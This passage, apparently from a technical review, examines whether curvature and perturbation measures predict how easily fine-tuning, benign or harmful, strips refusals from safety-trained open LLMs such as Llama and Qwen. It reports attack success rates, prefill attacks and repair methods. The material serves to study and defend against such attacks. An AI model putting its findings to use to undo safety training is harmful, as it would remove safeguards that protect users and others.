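The theories above measure distance in weight space, and distances there depend partly on arbitrary choices. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two weights, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function but have sharpness 2 and 100.01. (Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0 and w₁² + w₂².)

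In the rectifier networks that Dinh and colleagues study, multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the first layer's part of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Measuring the size of the flat region instead doesn't help, because the points with w₁w₂ = 1 form an infinitely long valley, and they show that the flat region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume. They argue that if sharpness can take any value for the same function, it can't explain how well that function generalises.

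*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) responds by discarding the scale of the spectrum and keeping its shape, meaning each eigenvalue's share of the total. This works in the example, where the shares are 1 and 0 at both points. But the supporting proof covers only changes of units that already preserve the shape. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, and a change of units divides the first by 100, its share falls from 99.99% to 99%. More elaborate changes can alter the shape arbitrarily.

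The rescaling objection has a better answer for brittleness than for generalisation, which depends only on the function and so is unaffected by rescaling. Fine-tuning acts on the weights, so rescaling can change its effect. Let the loss above be the safety loss, and suppose that a downstream loss falls by one unit for each unit increase in the product w₁w₂. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step of gradient descent on the downstream loss raises the product by 0.002 from (1, 1) and by 0.1 from (10, 0.1). The same training therefore damages the second model far more, although no behavioural test could have distinguished the two models beforehand.

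| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 | 50 |
| Safety loss after one step of gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.005 | 2,500 |
| Largest eigenvalue in Adam's units | 2 | 10.1 | 5 |
| Safety loss after one step of Adam, learning rate 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 25 |

The lower half of the table applies to most real fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues explain that Adam is governed by the preconditioned Hessian, in which the curvature along each weight is divided by the recent size of that weight's gradient. At the point (10, 0.1), the weight with the steep curvature also has the large gradient, so Adam takes relatively smaller steps along it. Preconditioning reduces the ratio between the two models' sharpness from 50 to 5, and the ratio between their damage from 2,500 to 25. The ordinary Hessian would therefore greatly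 overestimate how much more fragile the second model is under Adam.

How much of the difference remains also depends on how the fine-tuner picks the learning rate. Someone who lowers it until training is stable will use a much smaller one at (10, 0.1), which cancels some or all of the extra damage. Someone who copies a standard recipe won't make this adjustment, so the extra damage will remain.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, deliberately use rescaling to make open models resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They multiply the 25 largest singular values of five randomly chosen weight matrices by a large factor, and add a layer after each matrix that compensates exactly. On Llama-3.1-8B, even a factor of a billion changed standard benchmark scores by at most a point. With a factor of a million, every run that used AdamW, a common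 version of Adam, to fine-tune the model on harmful data diverged within about ten steps, at all five learning rates tested. The unmodified model learned to comply in 40 to 293 steps.

This is strong evidence that rescaling changes how a model responds to fine-tuning, not just its measured sharpness. It also means that a sharper model isn't always more brittle. When the rescaling factors were small, models trained with adaptive optimisers sometimes learned faster than the original model, because the gradients were larger and the steps were still stable. When the factors were large, fine-tuning ruined the model before it could learn anything. Rosati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo this protection, so they see it mainly as a guard against accidental misuse.

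High sharpness may also be hard to reach without rescaling the weights. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) trained weights to raise the trace of the Hessian while preserving their original outputs, and compared them with weights that had been rescaled in pairs. None of the training runs reached the combination of high trace and unchanged outputs that rescaling produces directly. If this holds more widely, a very high sharpness reading on a safety-trained model is more likely to reflect badly balanced weights than an unusual kind of refusal. That imbalance can be a real weakness, but a developer could correct it by rebalancing the weights, without further safety training.

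An auditor who expects fine-tuning with Adam should therefore measure safety curvature in Adam's units. These units depend on the sizes of the downstream gradients, which the auditor can estimate from a sample of likely fine-tuning data.

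## Curvature measured in safety-trained models before and after fine-tuning

In the most direct measurement so far, Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made the measured curvature much lower, yet fine-tuning on 100 benign examples was still enough to remove most of the refusals. This is evidence against the idea that a brittle model should have high safety curvature, which an auditor could look for. That idea follows if refusals depend on a few steep directions, as Springer and colleagues assume.

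### Sharpness before and after 100 examples

Guo and colleagues gave two released chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The larger set paired harmful requests from a public dataset with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, in five passes through the data.

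To measure curvature, they computed an empirical Fisher for each weight matrix in each layer, using 100 harmful requests with refusals as the targets. For comparison, they did the same with 100 science questions from SciQ, with the correct answers as the targets. The published spectra appear to come from Llama alone, since they include layer 31 and Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers.

In the released Llama model, safety curvature was more concentrated than quiz curvature. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety and 27.1% for the quiz. In layer 30, the second-to-last, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. Safety training on 10,000 examples then cut the largest safety eigenvalue to about a hundredth of its former size in most layers.

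Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered sharpness further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. The largest rise, 11.2-fold, was in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output back into the model's running internal state. Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model on the quiz and tuned it on the same 100 examples, and its quiz sharpness in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

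The table gives attack success rates on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | ASR before tuning | ASR after 100 Alpaca examples | ASR after 100 Dolly examples | MMLU before and after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 68.6%, 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 66.5%, 52.5% |
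| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 63.1%, 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 74.3%, 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 74.0%, 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 73.7%, 68.7% |

The loss of refusals also appeared on another test and with another training method. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples resisted 90.5% of attacks before tuning and 47.0% afterwards, close to the released model's 44.8%. A Llama model that learned to refuse through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67.0%.

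Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general ability as mild by comparison, which fits Qwen well but Llama less well. The Llama model trained with 10,000 safety examples lost about two fifths of its MMLU margin over guessing. A less damaging training run might have left a different pattern of curvature.

### An alarm on high sharpness would have missed it

An auditor who took a low curvature reading as reassurance would have passed the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples. By the quadratic formula, a hundredfold drop in sharpness lets the weights move ten times as far for the same worst-case damage. But the same training recipe raised the attack success rate by 60 percentage points in this model and by 69 in the much sharper released model. The difference is small, though in the expected direction, and comes from a single pair of models.

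The 11.2-fold rise can't serve as a warning either, because Guo and colleagues measured it after the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. By then, an auditor could detect the failure by sending the model such requests. A score averaged over all layers might even have fallen during tuning, since the middle layers became flatter.

The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes the last layers sharp, and this sharpness then makes refusals fragile. If so, curvature must rise before at least some of the damage to refusals occurs. Measurements at several points during the 25 training steps would show the order, but the published comparison covers only the start and end.

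All six starting models were brittle under full fine-tuning. Without a sturdy one among them, the experiment could not have shown that any reading separates brittle models from sturdy ones, however good the reading was. (Some runs with LoRA or sharpness-aware training did much less damage, but these change how the model is tuned, not the model an auditor receives.)

### Was the flatness real?

The hundredfold drop may be due more to the estimator than to the model. Guo and colleagues drew their 100 requests from the 10,000-example training set, so the safety-trained model had already seen them five times with the same target refusals. The empirical Fisher shrinks as a model fits its targets, and *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) points out that it approaches zero at any optimum.

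A change in the wording of refusals could account for much of the drop. The released Llama model already refused most harmful requests in its own words, and the fine-tuning targets used GPT-4o's wording. Suppose a model refuses every request both before and after training, and a single weight sets the probability, through a logistic function, that it uses GPT-4o's opening rather than another. If training raises that probability from 10% to 91%, the empirical Fisher on GPT-4o's opening falls a hundredfold, from 0.9² = 0.81 to 0.09² = 0.0081. The true Fisher barely changes, going from 0.09 to 0.082.

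Curvature can also be lower on training data than on new data. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports gradient and Hessian norms more than ten times as large on test examples as on training examples. Those norms describe how image classifiers respond to changes in the input, not in the weights, so they are only an analogy. But if safety-trained models had a gap of that size, measurements on their training data would greatly understate their curvature on new data.

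The later rise could also be partly mechanical, because a model's gradient on a target refusal grows as that refusal becomes less likely. In a one-weight model that gives the target 99% of the time, a fall to 96.7% raises the empirical Fisher elevenfold but the true Fisher only about threefold. For the same reason, one would expect the quiz gradients to rise less whatever the geometry, since quiz accuracy fell by 13.5 points, much less than refusals did.

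A larger gap between the model's probabilities and the targets doesn't explain the difference between layers. That gap feeds into the gradients of every layer, so by itself it should raise them all. Guo and colleagues instead found that the Fisher estimate rose at the end of the network and fell in the middle, consistently across five repetitions, so something about the late layers did change.

The concentration in one eigenvalue may also have a cause unrelated to safety. Refusals resemble each other, so their gradients probably share a large common part, which produces one large eigenvalue, as in Papyan's class averages. If each of 100 gradients is a shared part of length 1 plus an individual part of length 1.3, all at right angles, the largest eigenvalue makes up about 49% of the top 64. With individual parts of length 2.1, it makes up 27%. Guo and colleagues found these same shares for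 refusals and science answers respectively, and science answers do vary more than refusals. Measuring the share for a stock reply to harmless questions would show whether the concentration has anything to do with safety.

An auditor could avoid most of these problems by using harmful requests the model has not trained on and sampling the targets from the model itself. This might show that the safety-trained model's true sharpness is high, so the experiment is stronger evidence against an alarm based on this particular estimate than against curvature alarms in general.

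Some of the flatness was probably real, though. As in the earlier logistic example, the loss of a model that refuses confidently is flat at its starting weights but steep a short distance away, so even an accurate curvature measurement there can be falsely reassuring.

### The damaged models can still refuse

Guo and colleagues interpret the late rise as a routing failure, in which the model still recognises harmful requests but this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. They tested this by converting the model's internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

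They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another while both process the same request. They copied the state just before the model wrote its first word and measured the refusal margin. This margin is the score of the best refusal word minus that of the best compliant word. Copying the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin. Copying it from the tuned model into the safety-trained one made the margin negative.

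Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. The 96.9% figure is weak evidence for that, because only a normalisation step and the unembedding layer follow the final layer, so copying its state at the position that produces the first word almost copies the answer. If tuning had reduced the margin by the same amount at each of the 32 layers, patching after layer 8 would restore 25% of the loss, after layer 16 50%, and after layer 32 100%, even though the final layer caused only 1/32 of it.

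The jump between neighbouring layers is more informative. Guo and colleagues report that the effect grows with depth and dominates at the end, which gives their reading some support. A stricter test would patch an earlier position in the prompt, where the copied state can affect the answer only through later layers. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) patches a middle position this way in a pretrained Mamba model, which has a different architecture.

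*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that recognition survives, but finds that the change starts in earlier layers. It compared the internal states of a Llama-3-8B chat model before and after benign tuning. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but the states for harmful prompts moved considerably towards compliance along a direction that separates compliant answers from refusals. This shift began in the middle layers.

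Refusals are also easy to restore. After tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% in both model families, and 50 safety examples were enough after tuning on 5,000 benign ones. Without further training, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained with 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained with 256. *Safety at One Shot* reports full recovery from a single safety example, regardless of model size.

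Guo and colleagues checked general knowledge after the repair, but not whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests, which ten examples of pure refusal could easily cause. Even so, if ten examples can restore refusals, then refusals depend strongly on some direction in the weights, and the landscape can't be flat over the distance the weights move during that training.

### Bach and colleagues: a landscape that keeps its shape

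By contrast, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that tuning hardly changed the loss landscape on harmful content. They tuned three chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the 15,000 examples of Dolly, mostly with LoRA. The share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1 answered still rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

Part of the evidence is the correlation between loss before and after fine-tuning across the individual texts in a dataset. On the harmful instructions, it was at least 0.99 in all three models with LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. On other data, including medical questions and code, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. A preprint with the same title, by Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), also reports 0.77 for a Mistral model and 0.80 for Gemma 2, results that the journal version's table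 omits. The pattern holds in those two models too, but less strongly.

Bach and colleagues moved the weights of Llama-3-8B along two gradient-derived directions, over a 20-by-20 grid, and computed the loss on 32 texts at each point. They estimated the curvature across the grid before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two sets of values. Their "structural difference", which is 100% minus the absolute value of that correlation, was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general text. These correspond to correlations of 0.985 and 0.796.

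This need not contradict the 11.2-fold rise, because a correlation ignores scale. The structural difference would be 0% even if tuning had made the landscape a hundred times as curved at every point. It would also be 0% if every valley had become a hill of the same shape, because the formula drops the sign of the correlation. So the measure can show that the bumps stayed in the same places, but not that their sharpness stayed the same. It also covers only two directions among billions. For a LoRA-tuned Llama-3-8B, an appendix gives 12.79% for harmful content and 71.98% for general text. Harmful content still changed less, but the numbers don't seem very stable.

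The choice of loss matters even more. Guo and colleagues measured the loss on refusals, while Bach and colleagues measured it on harmful text, apparently the instructions themselves, since the dataset contains no answers. How well a model predicts an instruction has little to do with whether it obeys. In Bach and colleagues' results, harmful answers from Llama-3.1 became about eighteen times as common while the correlation stayed at 0.995, so an auditor would not have detected the change from the stable landscape.

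### Using curvature for repair

Bach and colleagues then built a repair method on their finding. It raises the loss on harmful text while keeping the loss on the user's task almost constant. The step is

Δ = H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the Hessian of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step where the task loss is steep and lengthens it where it is flat.

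Suppose the task loss has curvature 100 along one weight and 0.01 along another, and the gradient g of the loss on harmful text is (1, 1). A step of length 1 along g raises the loss on harmful text by 1.41 and the task loss by 25. A step of the same length along H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the task loss, raises the loss on harmful text by 1.00 and the task loss by 0.005.

Computing H⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a real model, so they approximate it from ten pairs of weight changes and the resulting gradient changes, and adjust only the LoRA weights. Some of the pairs come from harmful prompts, so H mixes curvature from harmful and other prompts. Three rounds with 50 harmful examples reduced the share of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen and from 21.4% to 0% in Llama-2, with little loss on other tasks. The repair was less complete when they had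 tuned all the weights, and 10.5% of answers remained harmful in Llama-3.1 and 22.5% in Llama-2.

Plain gradient ascent on the loss on harmful text worked far worse than the repair method. On Llama-3.1, it raised that loss from 8.8 to 25.9 but left harmful answers at 24.5%, while the repair method stopped at a loss of 15.5. This suggests that curvature helps choose an update direction, and it is further evidence that the loss on harmful text predicts refusal poorly.

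It is less clear that the repair depends on preserving the landscape, because Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ordinary training on ten examples in models where they had measured a change in curvature. The repaired models still answered 63.0% of harmful requests when the attacker supplied the first few words of the reply, compared with 47.4% before any tuning. Bach and colleagues didn't report a second round of downstream tuning, so the repaired refusals may be as brittle as the original ones.

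### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

The repair relies on the claim that safety occupies a functionally distinct region, which tuning on other tasks mostly leaves unchanged. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute claims of this kind in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the safety-trained model and its base model and used the strongest directions of that difference as a candidate safety subspace.

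If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning updates should concentrate in them more than harmless ones do. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and the same fraction of both updates lay in the candidate subspace. When they kept only that part of each update, it raised both maths accuracy and harmfulness more than a random part of the same size did. They conclude that the directions strongly affect the models' behaviour in general, whether useful or harmful.

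In at least one model, Llama-2-7B, the top directions seem to matter more for harm than for maths. Keeping the top half of the directions produced 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 25% for random directions, and 60% of the full gain in maths, compared with 50% for random directions. The maths percentages are uncertain because the underlying scores were rounded.

In another test, they tuned on maths mixed with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, which lowered both harmfulness and maths accuracy. When they compared the strongest directions of the different updates, the harmful update overlapped most with the maths update, not with the safety training that it undid. A small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation gave the same results.

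Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace in the models' internal states either, since the states produced by harmful and harmless prompts varied mostly along the same directions. This is compatible with the clean separation Zhang and colleagues saw, because two sets of points can vary along the same 99 directions and still lie apart along one more. Their directions would then overlap by about 99%, and a simple classifier could still tell the two sets apart without error.

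Earlier researchers found single directions in models' internal states that switch refusal on or off. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this, but say that controlling refusal along a direction doesn't mean safety is stored only there. Jiang's experiments on small models illustrate the difference. Deleting the direction that a linear classifier used to read a quantity often hurt the model's performance, but a newly fitted classifier could still read the same quantity from what remained, with accuracy unchanged at 1.000 in one case.

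### Steep directions and shared directions

Guo and colleagues cite Ponkshe's work among studies showing that safety occupies a low-dimensional subspace, but that work concludes nearly the opposite. Both sets of results can be right, because they describe different subspaces. Guo and colleagues look for directions in which changing the weights strongly affects refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues look for directions in which training moved the weights.

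The directions in which the weights moved most can differ greatly from the directions of highest curvature. For example, suppose the safety loss is ½(100x² + 0.01y²) and safety training moved the weights from (0.1, 5) to (0, 0). Almost all of the movement was along y, so a method based on weight differences would pick y as the safety direction. Yet the movement along x produced 80% of the improvement, and later changes along x do more damage than equal changes along y. The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues therefore don't rule out a small set of steep directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments cover only linear subspaces.

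Steep directions don't have to be specific to safety. Guo and colleagues found that safety curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not compare its top eigenvectors with those of the quiz. If the two sets are mostly the same, safety is both low-dimensional and entangled with everything else.

The findings of Ponkshe and Bach are harder to reconcile. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that filtering an update can't reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness. But Safe LoRA, which Bach and colleagues tested for comparison, filters updates using the same kind of difference between safety-trained and base weights. On Llama-3.1, it reduced harmful answers from 25.5% to 11.0%, while accuracy on school maths rose from 72.4% to 75.6%.

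The training data may explain this. In Ponkshe's test, a fifth of the data taught the model to give harmful answers. In Bach's, the data were benign and harmfulness was a side effect, which may be easier to remove. The pessimistic result may therefore not apply to audits of models fine-tuned on benign data.

Guo and colleagues' set-up could settle whether safety and quiz examples share the same steep directions. They computed 100 safety gradients and 100 quiz gradients on the same released model, and the dot products within and between the two sets are enough to calculate how much their top eigenvectors overlap. High overlap would support Ponkshe's account and make safety sharpness hard to distinguish from general sensitivity. Low overlap would mean that refusals have separate steep directions, and an auditor could then check whether a planned fine-tuning run would move the model along them.

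## Experiments that perturb the weights of safety-trained models

Hessian eigenvalues describe the curvature of the loss at one point, so they can miss a collapse in refusals that begins a short distance away. Perturbation experiments test for that collapse directly. The experimenter picks a direction d in weight space, sets the weights to θ + αd for growing values of α, and counts how many harmful requests the model still refuses at each step. This requires no derivatives, but the result depends heavily on the choice of d.

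### The safety basin and the VISAGE score

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) perturbed the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from Llama-2. They drew random directions and scaled them layer by layer to match the norm of each layer's weights, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its norm. At each of 20 steps from α = −0.5 to 0.5, each model answered 80 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

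In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its starting level up to some distance from the original weights, then rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. It also appeared with a different automatic judge and a second set of harmful requests, and it was wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Their VISAGE score summarises the basin in one number. It subtracts each perturbed model's attack success rate from 100 and averages the results over the steps and three random directions. A model with a rate of 0% at half the steps and 40% at the other half would score 80. As written, the formula leaves out perturbed models with a rate of 100%, so a model that refuses everything up to α = 0.2 and nothing beyond it would score 100, as would a model whose refusals last until 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE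 as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

Some of the measured safety failures reflect incoherent output rather than unsafe answers. At α = 0.5, Llama-2 produced strings of word fragments, which the phrase check counts as successful attacks. At α = −0.25, however, the model stopped refusing while it was still coherent. It solved a simple arithmetic problem and began a fluent tutorial on spreading computer viruses.

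### How well VISAGE ranked two models

Peng and colleagues tested whether the score predicts the effect of fine-tuning by training Llama-2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The table lists attack success rates on 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
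| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score lost slightly less safety each time. But a random guess would rank two models correctly half the time, and the largest gap is 4 points, smaller than the typical difference between random seeds in Cao and colleagues' runs. The ordinary attack success rate before tuning also ranks the two models correctly, so VISAGE added nothing to a plain safety test here. Peng and colleagues always tuned on harmful data, with or without safe examples mixed in, so the comparison gives little evidence about benign tuning.

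*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later states the result more strongly, saying that models with higher initial VISAGE need more harmful data before their safety training breaks. But in Peng and colleagues' comparison, ten examples were enough to break both models.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. An early Mistral model scored 74.11 with its default prompt, 20.78 with none and 85.66 with Llama-2's. Changing the prompt can also reverse a ranking. A later Mistral model scored higher than Vicuna-7B-v1.5 when each had its default prompt (82.04 to 77.37), but lower when neither had a prompt (64.90 to 73.56). An auditor would have to use the same prompt for all models, although anyone who fine-tunes an open model can choose a different one.

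Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of fine-tuning across the basin. Tuning on 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2 out of the basin, while adding 100 safe examples kept it inside. Their conclusion that the model stays safe as long as tuning keeps it within the basin is nearly true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model still refuses. An auditor needs to know before fine-tuning whether the path will leave the basin.

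### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of changing a model's weights in several kinds of direction. For random directions, they added noise of the same typical size to every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, then tested general knowledge, maths, coding and safety (refusals). All four abilities had basins, or regions around the original weights where performance barely changes. In Qwen2.5-7B, safety scores did not change with noise up to 0.001 per weight. Coding was less robust, falling from 88% to 80% at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

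Larger models had wider basins. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights had hardly any basin, and the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge. In Mistral it was much narrower, so Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may damage Mistral's safety more easily, though they did not test this. The Mistral model is apparently Ministral-8B, which often complied with Cao and colleagues' harmful requests even before tuning, so an ordinary safety test would already have raised doubts about it.

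Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the worst-case direction, the one that does the most damage. Every ability of every model collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, so a score based on this test would rate all the models as equally brittle. The steps may have been too coarse, though. If the spacing was the same as for random noise, 0.0005 per weight, the first step moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights a total distance of about 42. Much shorter steps might reveal differences between the models.

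Fine-tuning directions gave results in between. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the direction from the original model to a tuned version of it. The basin looked like the one for random noise when the tuned version was Qwen's official long-context model, and it was narrower when the model had been tuned on Alpaca. In the direction of a version tuned for ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, refusals collapsed quickly while the other abilities held.

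| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 | Mostly intact |
| Official long-context version | 152 | Intact |
| Back to the base model | 26 | Safety training undone |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | Narrower basin along this line |
| Harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 | Rapid collapse along this line |

Tuning on harmful examples moved the weights about 1/3,500 as far as the harmless noise did. The basin's supposed radius holds only for random directions, and undoing all of Qwen's post-training would move the weights only about a tenth of that radius. Chen and colleagues note that common fine-tuning runs stay within a distance of 251 from the starting point, and take this as confirmation that benign tuning inside the basin preserves abilities. But Guo and colleagues removed most of the same Qwen model's refusals by tuning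 it on 100 Alpaca examples, and if they used Adam, the weights moved at most about 110.

Adding random noise to the weights doesn't reveal the danger from a few steep directions because it mostly measures the average eigenvalue, as the random-update formula implies. In the earlier example of a Fisher matrix with eight eigenvalues of 100 and the rest zero, noise of 0.003 per weight raises the safety loss by only 0.0036 on average. A move of 0.071 along one of the eight steep directions raises it by 0.25, so such a model would be brittle despite its wide basin.

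Chen and colleagues argue that random noise should do at least as much harm as benign tuning, because tuning is meant to improve the model. Their measurements contradict this at equal distances. In a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, noise that moved the weights a distance of about 56 raised the loss on ordinary text from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on a different collection of web text moved the weights only 0.56 but raised the loss to 3.51.

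### What "90% of directions" covers

Chen and colleagues added a statistical test because a few random directions might be unusually safe by chance. They drew 100,000 samples for Qwen2.5-7B and used the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard way to calculate a lower limit on a success rate from a count of successes. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions left the AdvBench score exactly unchanged at noise of 0.01 per weight, and more than 65% did so at 0.02.

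Chen and colleagues give the width of the same safety basin as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another, so the width is uncertain by up to a factor of ten. The model's coding score had already reached zero at a noise level of 0.006, between those two values.

The random-perturbation test also does not cover nine tenths of the directions that fine-tuning might take. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.00001 with any given fine-tuning direction, and the chance that even one of 100,000 draws reaches 0.001 is practically zero. The test very reliably measures the effect of random noise, but it does not examine the directions that concern an auditor.

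### Flat scores above a sloping likelihood

Peng and colleagues thought only safety had a basin shape, because scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually under the same kind of noise. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. They found basins in every ability when they graded the model's written answers as pass or fail, but a smooth slope when they scored the likelihood of the answers, which they say is what Peng and colleagues did. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* still presents abrupt safety loss and gradual capability loss as a difference in geometry, but much of the difference may come from the scoring.

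A gradual change in log-odds can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, always takes the more probable option, and starts with log-odds of 5 in favour of refusal. If moving the weights lowers the log-odds by 5 per unit of distance, the model refuses until the distance reaches 1 and complies beyond it.

| Distance moved | Probability of refusal | Loss on the refusal | Answer |
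|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 0.079 | Refuses |
| 0.9 | 62.2% | 0.474 | Refuses |
| 1.1 | 37.8% | 0.974 | Complies |

The loss rises throughout, but the answer changes only once, at a distance of 1. The pass-or-fail score has zero curvature everywhere else, so its Hessian would be useless. The Hessian of the likelihood gives information about the slope but does not show where the answer changes. Suppose a second model starts with log-odds of 10 and loses 10 per unit of distance. Its refusals also fail at a distance of 1, but its curvature at the start is 0.0045, compared with 0.17 for the first model. An auditor using the Hessian would judge the second model to be 37 times flatter, although both basins have the same width.

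Thresholds on single words can't be the whole explanation, however. Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, with each copy always choosing its most probable next word. All the copies refused, but in different words. The noise had therefore pushed some word choices past their thresholds, but not the choice to refuse. This was only one request, but it suggests that refusals withstand noise better than their wording does.

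### A guarantee from the width of the basin

A wide basin does give a mathematical guarantee against every direction, including the worst. Let p be the average share of requests that the model refuses when each weight receives random noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance s, Chen and colleagues show that the average share after tuning, with the same noise added, is at least

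Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for certifying image classifiers. The noise turns one model into a cloud of models. Fine-tuning shifts the cloud, and if the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so their average behaviour can't differ much.

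The guarantee covers only small moves because s is the distance over all the weights together, while σ is the noise in a single weight. Noise with σ = 0.003 moves Qwen2.5-7B by 251 in total, but the guarantee is useful only for distances near 0.003. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed refusal rate is at least 61% after a move of 0.003 and at least 2% after a move of 0.01. The harmful run moved 0.071, where the guaranteed rate is practically zero. Using Chen and colleagues' larger figure, σ = 0.03, raises it to 14%. For the Alpaca run, which moved 3.14, guaranteeing even 50% would require noise of about 2.5 per weight, more than a hundred times the size of a typical weight.

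The guarantee also applies only to a tuned model with fresh noise added to its weights, and someone who fine-tunes an open model has no reason to add that noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but argue that it rarely follows the worst direction. That may be true, but in that case the protection does not come from the theorem.

### Moving along the direction of safety training

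Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far a model's weights can move in two directions before its refusals fail. The alignment direction is the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its base model, and the harmful direction is the change in weights that harmful fine-tuning makes. In all three models tested, the weights could move 13 to 67 times farther along the alignment direction than along the harmful one. The last column shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 news-classification examples, a tenth of them replaced with harmful ones.

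| Model | Tolerated step, alignment direction | Tolerated step, harmful direction | Harmful answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 49.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 32.0% |

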